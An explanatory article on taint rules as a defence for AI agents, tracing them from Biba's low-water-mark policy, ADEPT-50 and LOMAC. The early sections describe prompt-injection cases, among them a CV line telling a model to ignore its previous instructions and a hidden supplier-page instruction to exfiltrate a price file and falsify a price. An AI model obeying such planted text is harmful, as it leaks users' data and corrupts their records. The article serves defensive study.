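# Biba's low-water mark, Perl's taint mode and TaintDroid as precedents for taint rules in AI agents

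## Why agents need rules about untrusted data

A taint rule limits what a program may do after it receives untrusted or sensitive data. The taint is a mark on the data, or on whatever has read it, showing that the data came from an untrusted or sensitive source. Before certain operations, the system checks for the mark and, if it finds one, refuses the operation or asks a person. Computer scientists have built such rules since the 1970s. Kenneth Biba's low-water-mark policy applied the idea to operating systems, the programming language Perl had a version called taint mode, and the research system TaintDroid applied it to Android apps. In 2025 and 2026, several groups built taint rules for AI agents in response to an attack called prompt injection.

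### How an agent comes to act on what it reads

An AI agent is a large language model with access to tools. The model only produces text. When it writes a request to fetch a page or send an email, a surrounding program called the harness carries out the request, adds the result to the conversation and runs the model again on the longer text. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes this loop as a sequence of prompts and responses in which each response depends on everything before it. This lets an agent build on earlier results, but it also means that a web page fetched at step two can affect an email sent at step five.

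Prompt injection is text in the material a model reads that the model obeys as if it were an instruction from its user. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview, and the model may do so. If the system has no tools, the only harm is a wrong score. But an agent may be able to delete database records or move money. For this reason, *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) treats injection as a problem of authorization rather than content.

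Programmers have dealt with this confusion of data with commands before. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries, which fix the structure of the command before adding the user's input, so the database never parses the input as a command. This works because SQL has a grammar, but a language model has no comparable way to separate commands from data. As David C explains, it only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, whoever wrote it.

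An attack on an agent can look like ordinary email. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an email that outside researchers reported in 2025. It begins as a routine follow-up about a restructuring, with a short list of action items. Further down, it tells the reader's "assistant tool" that it has full authorization to take an employee's name and address from the inbox and submit them to a compliance system, which the attacker controlled. The attack worked in half of the tests when a user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails about a new employee process. A filter that looks for malicious phrases would find little in such a message, and OpenAI compares the filter's job to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

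Models have become much more resistant to prompt injection since then. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), indirect attacks, which arrive in emails, web pages, files or tool results, succeeded between 2.94% and 3.77% of the time against the three GPT-5.6 models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that resistance to indirect attacks rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so roughly one attack in 480 still worked. Whether that is enough depends on how often an attacker can try, and an attacker who plants text on a public web page gets a try every time an agent reads it. For Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, Narisetty and colleagues cite a success rate of 4.7% for one attempt and 63.0% for a hundred. Those figures don't carry over to Astra, but they show how a small failure rate can grow with repeated attempts.

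A taint rule restricts what can happen after the model may have obeyed an attacker, so it doesn't depend on the model resisting the attack. Ordinary permissions can't do this on their own. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes access control as a yes-or-no gate, under which an agent either may send email or may not. An agent that needs email for its legitimate work can therefore also send email on an attacker's behalf, unless the permission also depends on what the agent has read.

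### A supplier's page, an email and a price file

Suppose a user in a purchasing department asks an agent to read the new price list on a supplier's web page, email a summary to the user's manager, and then update the company's price file. Someone has hidden a line on the supplier's page with instructions for any AI system to send the existing price file to an outside address and enter a false price for bolts.

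A source is a place where marked data enters, here fetching the page. A sink is an operation at which the system checks the mark, here sending the email and writing the file. The mark is usually a label such as "untrusted", and propagation means passing labels from inputs to whatever the program makes from them. An attacker needs a source to influence the agent and a sink where that influence does damage. OpenAI uses the same terms for its own defences in ChatGPT.

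The mark can apply to the agent's whole session. The session starts out trusted, then counts as untrusted from the time the agent fetches the page until the session ends. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) gives a small example in which a program fetches data from phony.com. The program's running label then includes phony.com, so a later write to a sink that requires the user's own level of trust stops with an error. Applied to the supplier's page, a strict rule would refuse both the email and the file update. This would stop the attacker from getting anything, but it would also leave the user without the summary or new prices. A milder rule would hold each action until the user approves it.

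In plain language, whole-session taint means that a model that processes information from some party drops to that party's privileges. David C takes this version from an exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. A supplier can't write to the company's price file, so an agent that has read the supplier's page can't either. The rule is less clear for email. Any supplier can email the manager, but not from the user's account or with the company's files attached, and the rule doesn't specify how much of the email tool the agent should keep.

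Alternatively, the system can mark individual values. The text of the page is then untrusted, while the manager's address and the name of the price file stay trusted because they came from the user. The rule for email might require a trusted recipient and accept any text in the body. Under that rule, the agent can send the summary to the manager but can't send anything to the outside address from the hidden line, because that address is untrusted. Blocking the summary because the agent had read the page would be over-tainting, which means marking data that the source did not meaningfully influence, in this case the manager's address.

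The price file is harder because the new prices do come from the page. If the file accepts only trusted values, the legitimate update fails under value-level labels just as it does under whole-session taint. Allowing it requires endorsement, a deliberate step that raises the trust given to data. The user could review and approve the new prices, or a program could accept any number within ten percent of the old one, though that check would also pass a false price that is eight percent too high. Perl programmers call endorsement untainting or laundering. Garby and colleagues make it an explicit command in their agent language, so that a reviewer can find every place where a program uses it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests that a signature from an authenticated author might sometimes justify more trust, although a signed price list can still contain a wrong price.

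Value-level labels work only if something keeps the values apart. If one model reads both the user's request and the page, then writes an email address, the harness can't determine whether the page influenced the choice. To be safe, it has to treat everything the model writes from then on as untrusted, which is whole-session taint again. Several designs therefore keep the page away from the model that makes the plan. In Willison's dual-LLM pattern, one model plans and calls the tools without reading untrusted text, while another reads the text, has no tools, and returns values. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) names two systems from 2025, CaMeL and FIDES, as implementations.

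The choice between the two placements predates agents. Denning and Denning (1977), in *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow*, sorted the systems of their day in much the same way. Some controlled a whole process based on everything it could read, even when an output depended on only part of the input. These were generally easy to build because they didn't analyze the program itself. Others analyzed the program's structure to determine which inputs reached which outputs, which made them more complex.

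### Explicit and implicit flow

Following data through a program means knowing when one value has influenced another. In an explicit flow, data reaches a result because the program copies it or computes with it:

```
new_price = page_price * 1.2
price_file["bolts"] = new_price
```

Here propagation is simple. The label on `page_price` passes to `new_price` and from there to the entry in the file. In an implicit flow, data influences a result only through which branch or action the program chooses:

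```
reorder = True
if page_says_discontinued: reorder = False
```

The program copies nothing from the page into `reorder`, which always holds one of two constants from the program itself. But its final value still reveals what was on the page, and whoever wrote the page decided whether the company will reorder.

A system that attaches labels while the program runs can miss implicit flows. If the page contains "discontinued", the program executes the assignment and the system can mark `reorder` as untrusted. Otherwise the program skips the assignment, and `reorder` stays true with a clean label, even though the page determined that outcome too. Dorothy Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, discussed an example by J. S. Fenton in which two such tests in a row produce a complete, unmarked copy of a secret. She proposed analysing the program beforehand and updating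 the label of every variable that the skipped branch could have changed. Garby and colleagues later built a leak on the same pattern against CaMeL.

Whole-session taint handles this better because it marks everything the agent writes after the read, whatever the reason. It still misses cases where untrusted data leads the agent not to write something. Denning split Fenton's example between two processes run one after the other, and the leak came back. In the agent equivalent, a session would read the supplier's page and, because of it, leave an existing "hold all orders" note in place. A new session would then start with a clean label, find the unmarked note and act on it.

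Much of an injected instruction's effect on an agent is implicit flow. A line such as "do not update the price of bolts" changes what the agent does without putting any of its text into a file or email. The change happens inside the model, where there are no branches for a compiler to inspect.

### Integrity and confidentiality

The hidden line on the supplier's page was meant to cause two kinds of harm. Putting a false price in the file violates integrity, the requirement that untrusted data must not shape important actions. Sending the price file to an outsider violates confidentiality, the requirement that secrets must not leave the company. An integrity rule marks data from outside and checks for it before important actions, while a confidentiality rule marks the company's own data and checks for it before anything is sent out. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026),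 a survey, divides taint defences for agents into these two kinds. When one attack violates both requirements, either kind of rule may stop it. The email tool can keep the price file inside the company by rejecting the recipient as untrusted or by rejecting the attachment as secret.

Biba's policy and Perl's taint mode protect integrity. TaintDroid protects confidentiality by marking private data on a phone and checking for it at the network connection. Its evidence therefore applies to prompt injection in reverse, because a lost mark in TaintDroid lets a secret out, while a lost mark in an integrity system lets an attacker's data into an operation that should have refused it. Both kinds of system face much the same problem of preserving marks through copying and computation, but their attackers differ. An app's developer writes the code that handles the marked data and can write it to remove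 the mark, whereas a web page's author supplies only text and has to get the agent to handle the data.

Denning's 1976 paper supplied a common mathematics for labels. She defined an order, in which A → B means that information labelled A may flow to a place labelled B, and an operator ⊕ for combining labels. A value computed from data labelled A and data labelled B gets the label A ⊕ B, the lowest label that both A and B may flow into, so its label reflects both inputs. The value may go to a place labelled C only if A ⊕ B → C. An order in which every pair of labels has such a combination, and a matching greatest lower bound, is called a lattice. Garby and colleagues use a small lattice with two marks, "untrusted" and "secret", which give four labels: neither mark, either one alone, or both. Combining two labels keeps every mark that appears in either. If the summary for the manager compares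 the supplier's new prices with the company's confidential margins, it carries both marks and can't go to a sink that accepts untrusted text but no secrets.

This order puts "untrusted" above "trusted" because trusted data may flow to untrusted places but not the reverse. Biba described the same rule with the order reversed. His most trusted level is at the top, so combined data takes the lowest level among its inputs.

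*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* and Garby and colleagues both cite Denning's paper, so its influence on the agent systems is documented. The evidence for Biba's influence is more mixed. Narisetty and colleagues use his rules to explain agent defences, and they read RTBAS, one of the systems they compare, as enforcing the same rule. But they also say that RTBAS does not invoke Biba by name, so their reading is evidence only that it resembles his work.

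## Biba's low-water-mark policy

Kenneth Biba developed the low-water-mark policy at the MITRE Corporation, a contractor to the US Air Force. MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a revision of a 1975 report, contains the policy, a proof of what it guarantees and Biba's reasons for recommending a different one. The Air Force wanted a computer that many people could use at once for work at different classification levels. The plan was to add a security kernel, a small protected core that checks every access a program makes, to the time-sharing operating system Multics. Biba dealt with who may change classified information, while designers of such systems had so far dealt with who may see it.

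### Direct and indirect sabotage

In Biba's sense, a program has integrity if people can trust it to keep to a well-defined code of behaviour. He assumed that someone had already checked that the program worked properly, and he wanted to stop anyone from corrupting it afterwards, which he called sabotage. In direct sabotage, an attacker's program overwrites another program's code or data. In indirect sabotage, the attacker supplies bad data or a bad subroutine and waits for the other program to use it. Biba compared the two to attacking someone with a knife and poisoning their food. Indirect sabotage is harder to stop because the system has to know where data originally came from and what route it took. Biba left it to program verification to deal with the damage a program does to itself through its own errors.

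One of Biba's examples is a database of interstate transport routes. Many unimportant programs read it, but military logistics programs depend on it in a national emergency. Secrecy labels can't protect this database. Everyone has to be able to read it, so it must have a low secrecy level, and the secrecy rules let any program at that level write to it. He therefore gave every subject (an active program or process) and every object (a passive store of data, such as a file) a separate integrity level.

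Biba reused the names TOP SECRET, SECRET and CONFIDENTIAL for integrity levels but defined them by the harm that unauthorised modification could do. A route table at the TOP SECRET integrity level can be open to every reader. A level could also include compartments for areas of work such as logistics or budget control. He thought one judgement of a person's trustworthiness could determine both their security and integrity levels, since someone who can be trusted not to leak information is unlikely to sabotage it.

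Defined this way, an object's level measures its importance. *Integrity*, a set of Purdue University lecture slides, distinguishes this from the quality of the object's information, which should be at least as high as its importance and may be higher. The low-water-mark policy considers only the level, so a program that reads an accurate but unimportant file loses as much trust as if the file were full of errors.

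### The high-water mark on ADEPT-50

Biba adapted his policy from an earlier rule for secrecy, and he cited the source. Weissman, in *Security controls in the ADEPT-50 time-sharing system* (1969), described a system for IBM mainframes that kept a running record of the most secret file each job had opened. A job was one user's session, with up to four programs in it. With A(e) for the record after the job has opened its e-th file, the rule was:

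```
A(0) = the lowest level
A(e) = max{ A(e-1), level of the e-th file }
```

A second record collected the compartments of all those files. Weissman called the two records the high-water mark, after the bathtub ring that shows how high the water has been. When a job created a file, ADEPT-50 used the current mark as the file's classification, so people didn't have to inspect each new file. The mark was a reasonable guess because most new files come from existing ones. By Weissman's account, it was rarely too low but tended to be too high for files created late in a session. Users could lower a job's clearance with a command, though never below the mark, and the system could print the mark on the terminal about every hundred lines as a reminder.

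The mark only labelled new files, so a job that had opened a SECRET file could still write to an existing unclassified one. In NRL Report 8489, a survey of security models for the US Naval Research Laboratory, C. E. Landwehr pointed out that a Trojan horse (a useful-looking program with a hidden purpose) could copy secrets out this way. Biba made the same criticism in a footnote, and in his version the system refuses the write.

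That change makes the rule safer but much harder to use. Landwehr reported that ADEPT-50 ran at several sites in the Pentagon and that users found its interface acceptable. Its mark left them with some overclassified files, whereas Biba's makes a program lose access. Overclassification is the milder problem, but it still worried Landwehr. Because ADEPT-50's mark never fell during a run, people would get used to downgrading overclassified files, and a mistaken or malicious downgrade would then be harder to notice.

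Biba reversed the high-water mark to protect integrity. A high-water mark tracks the most secret data a program has read, while Biba's low-water mark tracks the least trustworthy. Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering* describes the two principles as duals and the ADEPT-50 policy as the first multilevel security policy.

### The three axioms

Subjects in Biba's model can observe, modify and invoke. Observing means reading information in a way that can affect what the subject does next. Running a program file counts as observing it, because the subject reads its instructions from the file. Modifying means changing an object in a way that a later reader could detect. Invoking means asking another subject for a service. Biba treated invoking as a kind of modification, because the request changes the receiving subject's state.

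Write i(s) for the integrity level of a subject s, i(o) for that of an object o, and ≤ for "at or below". The axioms in the MITRE report are then:

- **A3.1:** when s observes o, the level of s becomes i′(s) = min{i(s), i(o)}.
- **A3.2:** s may modify o only if i(o) ≤ i(s).
- **A3.3:** s₁ may invoke s₂ only if i(s₂) ≤ i(s₁).

A3.1 lets a subject read any object, but reading a lower-level object demotes the subject to that object's level. A3.2 prevents direct sabotage by forbidding a subject to write to anything above its own level. Together the two axioms also prevent indirect sabotage, because a subject that has read low-level data can no longer write to high-level objects. A3.3 stops a less trusted subject from invoking a more trusted one and doing damage through it.

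With compartments, some levels are neither above nor below each other, so the "min" of two levels means the highest level at or below both. Suppose a subject at TOP SECRET for logistics and budget control reads a TOP SECRET file marked for logistics only. The subject drops to TOP SECRET for logistics and can no longer modify budget files, even though everything it has read is TOP SECRET.

Biba illustrated the policy with one subject and two objects. Subject S1 and object O1 are TOP SECRET, and object O2 is SECRET. At the start, S1 may modify both objects. When S1 reads O2, its level drops under A3.1 to SECRET, the minimum of its own level and O2's. S1 may still modify O2, but under A3.2 it can no longer modify O1, because O1's level is now above its own. S1 can still read O1, but this doesn't raise its level, because the minimum of SECRET and TOP SECRET is SECRET.

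If S1 had written to O1 before reading O2, both operations would have succeeded. After the read, the kernel would block even a write unrelated to O2, such as storing a number that S1 computed before it opened O2. This is over-tainting, and it also affects an agent under whole-session taint once the agent has read the supplier's page.

### What the theorem guarantees

An attacker's data may pass through several programs before it reaches anything important. Biba therefore defined an information transfer path, which is a sequence of objects o₁, …, oₙ₊₁ and a sequence of subjects s₁, …, sₙ in which each subject sᵢ observes oᵢ and modifies oᵢ₊₁. Information can move along the path because each subject reads from one object and writes to the next. Theorem T3.1 states that if such a path exists under the low-water-mark policy, then

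i(oₙ₊₁) ≤ i(o₁).

So the last object on the path can't have a higher level than the first. The proof assumes that no two accesses to the same object overlap, that each subject reads before it writes, and that every access on the path succeeds. If the kernel refuses one of them, there is no path. Written out link by link, the argument goes like this:

1. s₁ observes o₁. By A3.1, its level afterwards is at most i(o₁).
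2. s₁ modifies o₂. By A3.2, this can succeed only if i(o₂) is at or below the current level of s₁. Therefore i(o₂) ≤ i(o₁).
3. s₂ observes o₂, so its level is now at most i(o₂), which is itself at most i(o₁). Anything it then modifies has a level no higher than that.
4. The same reasoning applies to each later subject, which gives i(oₙ₊₁) ≤ i′(sₙ) ≤ i(oₙ) ≤ … ≤ i(o₁).

A subject may read other objects between its two steps on the path, but those reads can only lower its level, so the inequalities still hold.

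The proof does not depend on what the programs do with the data. A3.1 lowers a subject's level whether the subject copies the data, calculates with it or only uses it to choose a branch, so the policy also catches implicit flows like the one in the `reorder` example.

The guarantee is only as reliable as the labels, which people assign from outside the system. If someone labels a tampered subroutine TOP SECRET, programs can run it without demotion and write its results into TOP SECRET files. The theorem still holds, because every object on the path has the same level.

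The policy also depends on trusting subjects in a way that a secrecy policy doesn't. A program can't leak a secret it has never read, but it can produce bad data from good inputs, according to slides from Purdue University. The low-water mark therefore catches contamination from what a program reads but misses errors that start in the program. Biba accepted this limit, writing that an accident in a suitably privileged program would sometimes cause an improper change.

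T3.1 also rules out legitimate upward flows, since the three axioms contain no endorsement step. If the figures a clerk types have a low integrity level, no chain of programs can bring them into a high-level ledger. Someone has to examine the figures and raise their level through a process outside the axioms. UC Davis' course slides *Lecture 6* (2025) contrast this with the later Clark–Wilson model, in which a certified procedure must either validate untrusted input or reject it. The certifier approves the procedure, so doesn't have to approve each piece of data.

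### Biba's objections to his own policy

Right after the proof, Biba wrote that the policy "in practice, has rather disagreeable behavior". Each read may shrink the set of objects a subject can modify, which he thought made general-purpose programming "awkward at best". A subject could inadvertently disrupt its own processing by losing access to objects it needed to modify, a problem called self-revocation.

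Suppose a logistics program is halfway through updating the TOP SECRET route table when it reads a figure from a CONFIDENTIAL file. The read succeeds, but the next write to the route table fails, leaving the table half updated. The error appears at the write, although the read caused it. To prevent this, the programmer would have to know the level of every file the program might open, including the libraries it runs, and put all the low-level reads after the last high-level write. Many programs can't work in that order because they need the input to decide what to write.

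Calls between subjects have a similar problem. In the MITRE report, a subroutine-style call uses one invocation to start the service and another to return control to the caller. A3.3 allows invocation only at the same level or downward, so both invocations can succeed only if the two subjects are at the same level. If the service reads lower-level data, it drops below its caller and can't return control.

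Biba called the problem serious because there was "no recovery short of reinitializing the subject". Under A3.1 a subject's level can fall but not rise, so a demotion lasts for the rest of the subject's lifetime. A new subject can start at the old level, but without the information the old one had gathered. If it reads the same low-level file, or notes that the old subject saved after its demotion, its level drops too. Restarting helps when the low-level read was incidental to the job, but not when the job is to put information from a low-level source into a high-level file.

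According to the University of Illinois slides *Integrity Policies* (2009), subjects' levels fall as the system runs, and soon none of them can access high-integrity objects. An attacker could also cause a demotion deliberately. The theorem guarantees that the attacker's data stays out of the route table, but anyone who can get the logistics program to open a low-level file can stop the update.

### The alternatives

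Biba described four variations. They differ in what happens when S1, at TOP SECRET, reads the SECRET object O2 and then tries to write to the TOP SECRET object O1:

| Policy | S1 reads O2 | S1 then writes to O1 |
|---|---|---|
| Low-water mark | Succeeds; S1 drops to SECRET | Fails |
| Low-water mark for objects | Succeeds; S1 drops to SECRET | Succeeds; O1 drops to SECRET |
| Audit only | Succeeds; S1's corruption level drops to SECRET | Succeeds; O1's corruption level drops to SECRET |
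| Ring | Succeeds; no level changes | Succeeds; no level changes |
| Strict integrity | Fails | Succeeds |

**Falling levels for objects.** In this version the kernel never refuses a write. When s modifies o, the object's level becomes min{i(s), i(o)}, so a write by a less trusted subject lowers it. The logistics program could finish its update, but the route table would drop to CONFIDENTIAL, and so would every program that read it afterwards. Biba judged the policy ill-suited to a computer system. He expected careless behaviour to pull every subject and object down to the lowest level that anything had touched. He also objected that the policy only makes improper changes apparent and doesn't prevent them, which is little use to someone who needs a correct route table.

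**Auditing.** Subjects and objects keep their integrity levels, and each also has a current corruption level. Corruption levels fall by the same minimum rules, but the kernel never uses them to refuse anything. An object's corruption level is the level of the least trusted information that could have influenced it. An administrator could see that a TOP SECRET table had a corruption level of CONFIDENTIAL and investigate. Biba thought this might suit a generally benign community of users, but it would reveal a compromise only after the fact.

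Biba added that tracing which data accesses actually went into a subject's modification could refine the corruption level. If S1 read O2 but used only TOP SECRET data in what it wrote to O1, such a trace would show that O1 was still clean. He mentioned the refinement only in passing and didn't say how to build it. Value-level labels for agents rest on the same idea, although the resemblance alone doesn't show that their designers got it from Biba.

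Under Biba's ring policy, levels stay fixed and subjects may read anything. A3.2 and A3.3 still apply under new numbers, so no subject can modify or invoke anything above its own level. Biba named the policy after the protection rings in the Multics hardware. It eliminates self-revocation but gives up protection against indirect sabotage. A TOP SECRET program can read a CONFIDENTIAL file and copy it into a TOP SECRET one. According to the University of Illinois slides, the information-flow theorem holds for the ring policy too, but this two-step path is a counterexample, and Biba himself wrote that the policy gives no explicit protection against indirect threats. The policy makes sense only where people can trust each program to check its own input. Windows integrity levels later worked in a broadly similar way.

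The **strict integrity** policy also keeps levels fixed, but a subject may observe an object only if i(s) ≤ i(o). Subjects can't read down or write up. The flow theorem still holds, and its proof is shorter. For each link in a path, the writing rule gives i(oᵢ₊₁) ≤ i(sᵢ) and the reading rule gives i(sᵢ) ≤ i(oᵢ), so levels can't rise from one object to the next.

Under strict integrity, the failure happens earlier. The logistics program can't open the CONFIDENTIAL file, but it keeps its level and can continue with any work that doesn't need that file. Biba considered this simple recovery an advantage over the low-water mark. The disadvantage is that many objects become unreadable, even to a program that has no more high-level writes to make.

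Programs face more restrictions when the same computer also enforces secrecy. A program can then read a file only if the file's secrecy level is low enough and its integrity level is high enough, and it can both read and modify the file only if both levels match its own. A directory also needs an integrity level at least as high as that of everything inside it, because renaming the directory can send a program to the wrong file. Integrity levels therefore stay the same or fall on the way down the file tree, while secrecy levels stay the same or rise, and a program may be unable to access whole branches.

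Biba nevertheless recommended strict integrity for the Multics project. He thought it gave the greatest practicable protection and was relatively easy to understand, which mattered because the Air Force wanted formal proof that the kernel enforced its policy. The low-water mark gave similar protection, but he considered its changing levels undesirable in practice. He suggested the ring policy where strict integrity proved too cumbersome, and the audit for benign environments where no enforcement was practical. He expected that programmers would get used to the restrictions and that much of the difficulty would disappear, but he offered no user trials to support this.

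His recommendation affected what his name came to mean. According to UC Davis, the term "Biba Model" refers to the strict policy, while *Security Engineering* notes that people often formulate the model in terms of the low-water mark. So although a citation of Biba is good evidence that a later paper draws on the 1977 report, it doesn't establish which policy the paper draws on. The policy is clear for LOMAC, a Linux extension, because it implements the low-water mark.

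## LOMAC: the low-water mark on Linux and FreeBSD

LOMAC is a Linux kernel extension that enforces Biba's low-water-mark policy with two integrity levels. Timothy Fraser wrote it at NAI Labs, the research division of the software company Network Associates. He announced version 0.1 in June 1999 as an incomplete prototype that periodically crashed the kernel (tfraser 1999, *SECURITY*). When he released version 1.0 in January 2001, he thought it stable enough for everyday use and was using it himself (Fraser 2001, *Announce*). Fraser's *LOMAC* (2001), a conference paper from that June, gives the most detailed account of the design.

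The paper's subtitle is "MAC You Can Live With". MAC stands for mandatory access control, which is a set of rules that the operating system applies to every program and that users can't waive for their own files. Researchers had been adding MAC to UNIX systems for 25 years, but few people outside research used it. Fraser thought the likely reason was that it broke existing software, made work for administrators and disrupted people's habits. He wanted a module that an administrator could load into an ordinary Linux kernel without changing applications or writing site-specific rules, and that most users would hardly notice.

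Fraser (2000) put compatibility first and quality of protection second, as he wrote in *LWM*, a message to the mailing list of TrustedBSD, a project to add security features to FreeBSD. He conceded that a rival approach called Type Enforcement was better at limiting each program to the privileges it needs. The low-water mark's advantage was that users never have to pick a role or level from a list, because the kernel works out a program's level from what the program reads.

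### Two levels and a list of paths

LOMAC's high level contains the first process (init), the kernel's background processes, the system's programs and libraries, and the configuration files in `/etc`. The low level contains programs that read from the network, along with ordinary users' processes and files. A low process can't write to, truncate or delete a high file, or send a signal to a high process. When a high process reads or runs a low file, LOMAC demotes the process to low until it exits. Files never change level. These rules are Biba's axioms reduced to two levels, and Fraser cites Biba's report.

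Standard Linux file systems had nowhere to store an integrity level, so LOMAC derives each file's level from its path. Fraser gives three rules as an example:

```
level   applies to               path
high    the path and all below   /home/httpd
low     only what is below       /home
high    the path and all below   /
```

LOMAC checks the rules from the longest path to the shortest and uses the first one that fits. The web page `/home/httpd/html` is high, the user directory `/home/tfraser` is low, and `/home` itself is high. The real list had 25 rules, which Fraser fixed when he compiled the module. They roughly followed the existing UNIX boundary between files that belong to root (the administrator account) and everyone else's. UNIX already forbade most of what LOMAC forbade an ordinary user to do.

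Li, Mao and Chen (2007), in *Usable Mandatory Integrity Protection for Operating Systems*, criticised LOMAC for requiring someone to map files to levels by hand at each installation. This criticism doesn't fit the 2001 version, which came with one generic list for every machine. The list had a weakness with hard links, which give one file several names. If the names fell under different rules, the file's level depended on which name a program used. LOMAC blocked the creation of such links while it was running, but administrators had to avoid creating them before it started.

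LOMAC enforces its rules by intercepting system calls, the requests that programs make to the kernel. The kernel keeps a table with the address of the function that handles each call. LOMAC replaces the addresses of the security-relevant functions with those of its own wrappers. A wrapper checks the levels and returns an error if the rules forbid the operation. Otherwise it calls the original function and then records any change, such as a demotion. The usual UNIX permissions still apply, so an operation must be allowed by both them and LOMAC. LOMAC ignores the user's identity. According to NAI Labs' *LOMAC*, the project's web page, running as root therefore doesn't help a low process get around LOMAC's rules.

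### A root shell and a web server

The first process starts at the high level, and every new process inherits the level of the process that created it. When an administrator logs in as root at the machine's own keyboard, the login programs are high, and so is the shell they start. The shell stays high because it reads its start-up files from root's home directory, which is also high. An ordinary user's shell starts high too, but drops to low as soon as it reads its start-up files from a low directory under `/home`. LOMAC therefore gives each user the right level without a list of users.

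If root then displays a file from a user's home directory, the shell starts a child process to do it. The child drops to low when it reads the file, while the shell stays high and can still edit `/etc`. If the shell itself reads a low file, for example by executing the commands in a user's script directly, the shell drops to low. Root then has to log in again to get a high shell, because LOMAC never raises a process.

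A web server also starts high, because a high process launches it during boot. It stays high while it reads its configuration and the pages under `/home/httpd`. But LOMAC treats every network interface as a low file, so the server drops to low when it reads its first request. It can still serve pages, since low processes may read high files.

If that first request contains an attack that gives a stranger control of the server, the stranger controls a low process, and any shell it starts is low too. Even if that shell runs as root, the rules prevent it from replacing system programs, changing `/etc` or defacing the web pages. LOMAC can't distinguish a hijacked server from one that read the same data and still works properly, so it demotes both.

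### Self-revocation and pipes

*Towards more usable information flow policies for contemporary operating systems* (Sze, Mital and Sekar, 2014) explains why ordinary applications cope badly with self-revocation. Most programs gracefully handle a failure to open a file, but they aren't written to handle losing write permission once the file is open. A demotion can therefore make a program crash or malfunction, and even a program that checks every write for errors may leave a corrupted file behind.

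LOMAC could cause this failure because it compared levels at each read and write. Another developer on the TrustedBSD list had argued that a process should quickly lose write access to its open high-integrity files after touching low-integrity data, or the scheme would lose its benefits. Fraser answered that checking levels at every access achieved this without a separate mechanism for revoking permissions. The same check therefore stops contaminated data from reaching an open system file and interrupts harmless programs.

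Fraser met the problem many times in early prototypes when he ran the command `ps auxw | less` from a high shell. The program `ps` lists the running processes, `less` displays text one screen at a time, and the vertical bar creates a pipe that carries the output of the first to the second. The command failed in four steps:

1. The shell started `ps` and `less` at the high level, with a high pipe between them.
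2. `ps` read some low parts of `/proc`, where Linux publishes information about processes, and LOMAC demoted it.
3. `ps` tried to write its list to the pipe. LOMAC refused, because a low process can't write to a high object.
4. `less` received nothing and showed no output.

There was no attacker, and the blank screen gave the user no hint of the cause.

Fraser's remedy, which he had presented at an IEEE conference earlier in 2000, was to treat each process group as a single subject. A shell puts the programs in a pipeline into one group, so when `ps` read `/proc`, the integrity levels of `ps` and `less` dropped together. LOMAC made sure that only members of the group could use the pipe, then ignored reads and writes on it, and the list reached the screen. The developer on the mailing list would have preferred to leave terminal data unlabelled as it passed through pipes. Fraser objected that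 UNIX programs use pipes so often that it would be a shame not to control them.

The remedy caused some over-tainting, since `less` would drop even if `ps` never sent it anything. It also had trouble with cron jobs, which run on a schedule, because some of them use pipes differently. By September 2000 Fraser was testing a version that gave pipes their own levels. According to Secure Systems Lab's *Self-revocation Free Downgrading (SRFD)*, the lab's later design is more general than process groups because it also handles sockets, another channel between programs. That design prevents self-revocation by refusing to open the low file.

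Grouping processes didn't help with ordinary files either. Suppose root runs `ps auxw > /root/list` to save the list in root's home directory. The shell creates the file while everything is still high. Then `ps` reads `/proc`, drops to low and can't write to the file. Under LOMAC's rules, root would get an empty file.

### Programs that LOMAC never demotes

Some system programs have to carry data from low levels to high ones, which the policy forbids. LOMAC has a short list of trusted programs for this purpose, and it never demotes a process running one of them. Trust doesn't give a program any other privilege, so a trusted program that starts low stays low. But Fraser acknowledged that if an attacker compromised a trusted program running at the high level, LOMAC wouldn't stop it from damaging the rest of that level.

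The DHCP client, `pump`, gets the machine's network settings from a server and writes them to files such as `/etc/resolv.conf`, which lists the servers the machine uses to look up internet names. Without an exemption, LOMAC would lower `pump`'s level when it read the server's reply, and `pump` could not save the settings. With the exemption, an attacker who hijacked `pump` could also alter other system files. A malicious DHCP server might not need a bug in `pump`, because it could supply the address of a name server that the attacker controls, and LOMAC does not check the reply's contents.

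The system logger, `syslogd`, collects messages from other programs, many of them low, and adds them to a high log file. If LOMAC demoted `syslogd` when it received its first low message, it could no longer write to the log. An attacker who took over `syslogd` could erase the evidence of a break-in as well as change system files.

The logger also removes the taint from the messages it records. The log has a high level, so a program at that level can read it without demotion, even though an intruder may have caused some of the text. As with Biba's levels, the log's level in LOMAC reflects its importance, not the quality of its contents. Li and colleagues used logs to argue that a file needs separate records of these two properties. A log needs protection because intruders want to change it, but its contents are suspect because programs that read from the network write to it.

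The ssh daemon, `sshd`, lets administrators log in over the network. Older remote-login programs such as `telnetd` drop to the low level at their first network read, so the shells they start are also low and can't change the system's configuration, even as root. LOMAC exempts `sshd` from this drop so that it can start high shells. Each shell stays high because it reads the administrator's commands through a pseudo-terminal, a high-level device that stands in for a keyboard and screen, and not directly from the network.

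Li and colleagues gave `sshd` a similar exemption in their own system, and they wrote that an attacker who exploited a bug in `sshd` could take over the machine. They considered the risk reasonable because the exemption made remote administration possible. It exposes only `sshd` to such attacks, rather than every network service, and they expected more complicated services, such as web servers, to have more bugs. Under LOMAC, a stolen root password would also be enough to get a high-integrity shell through `sshd`.

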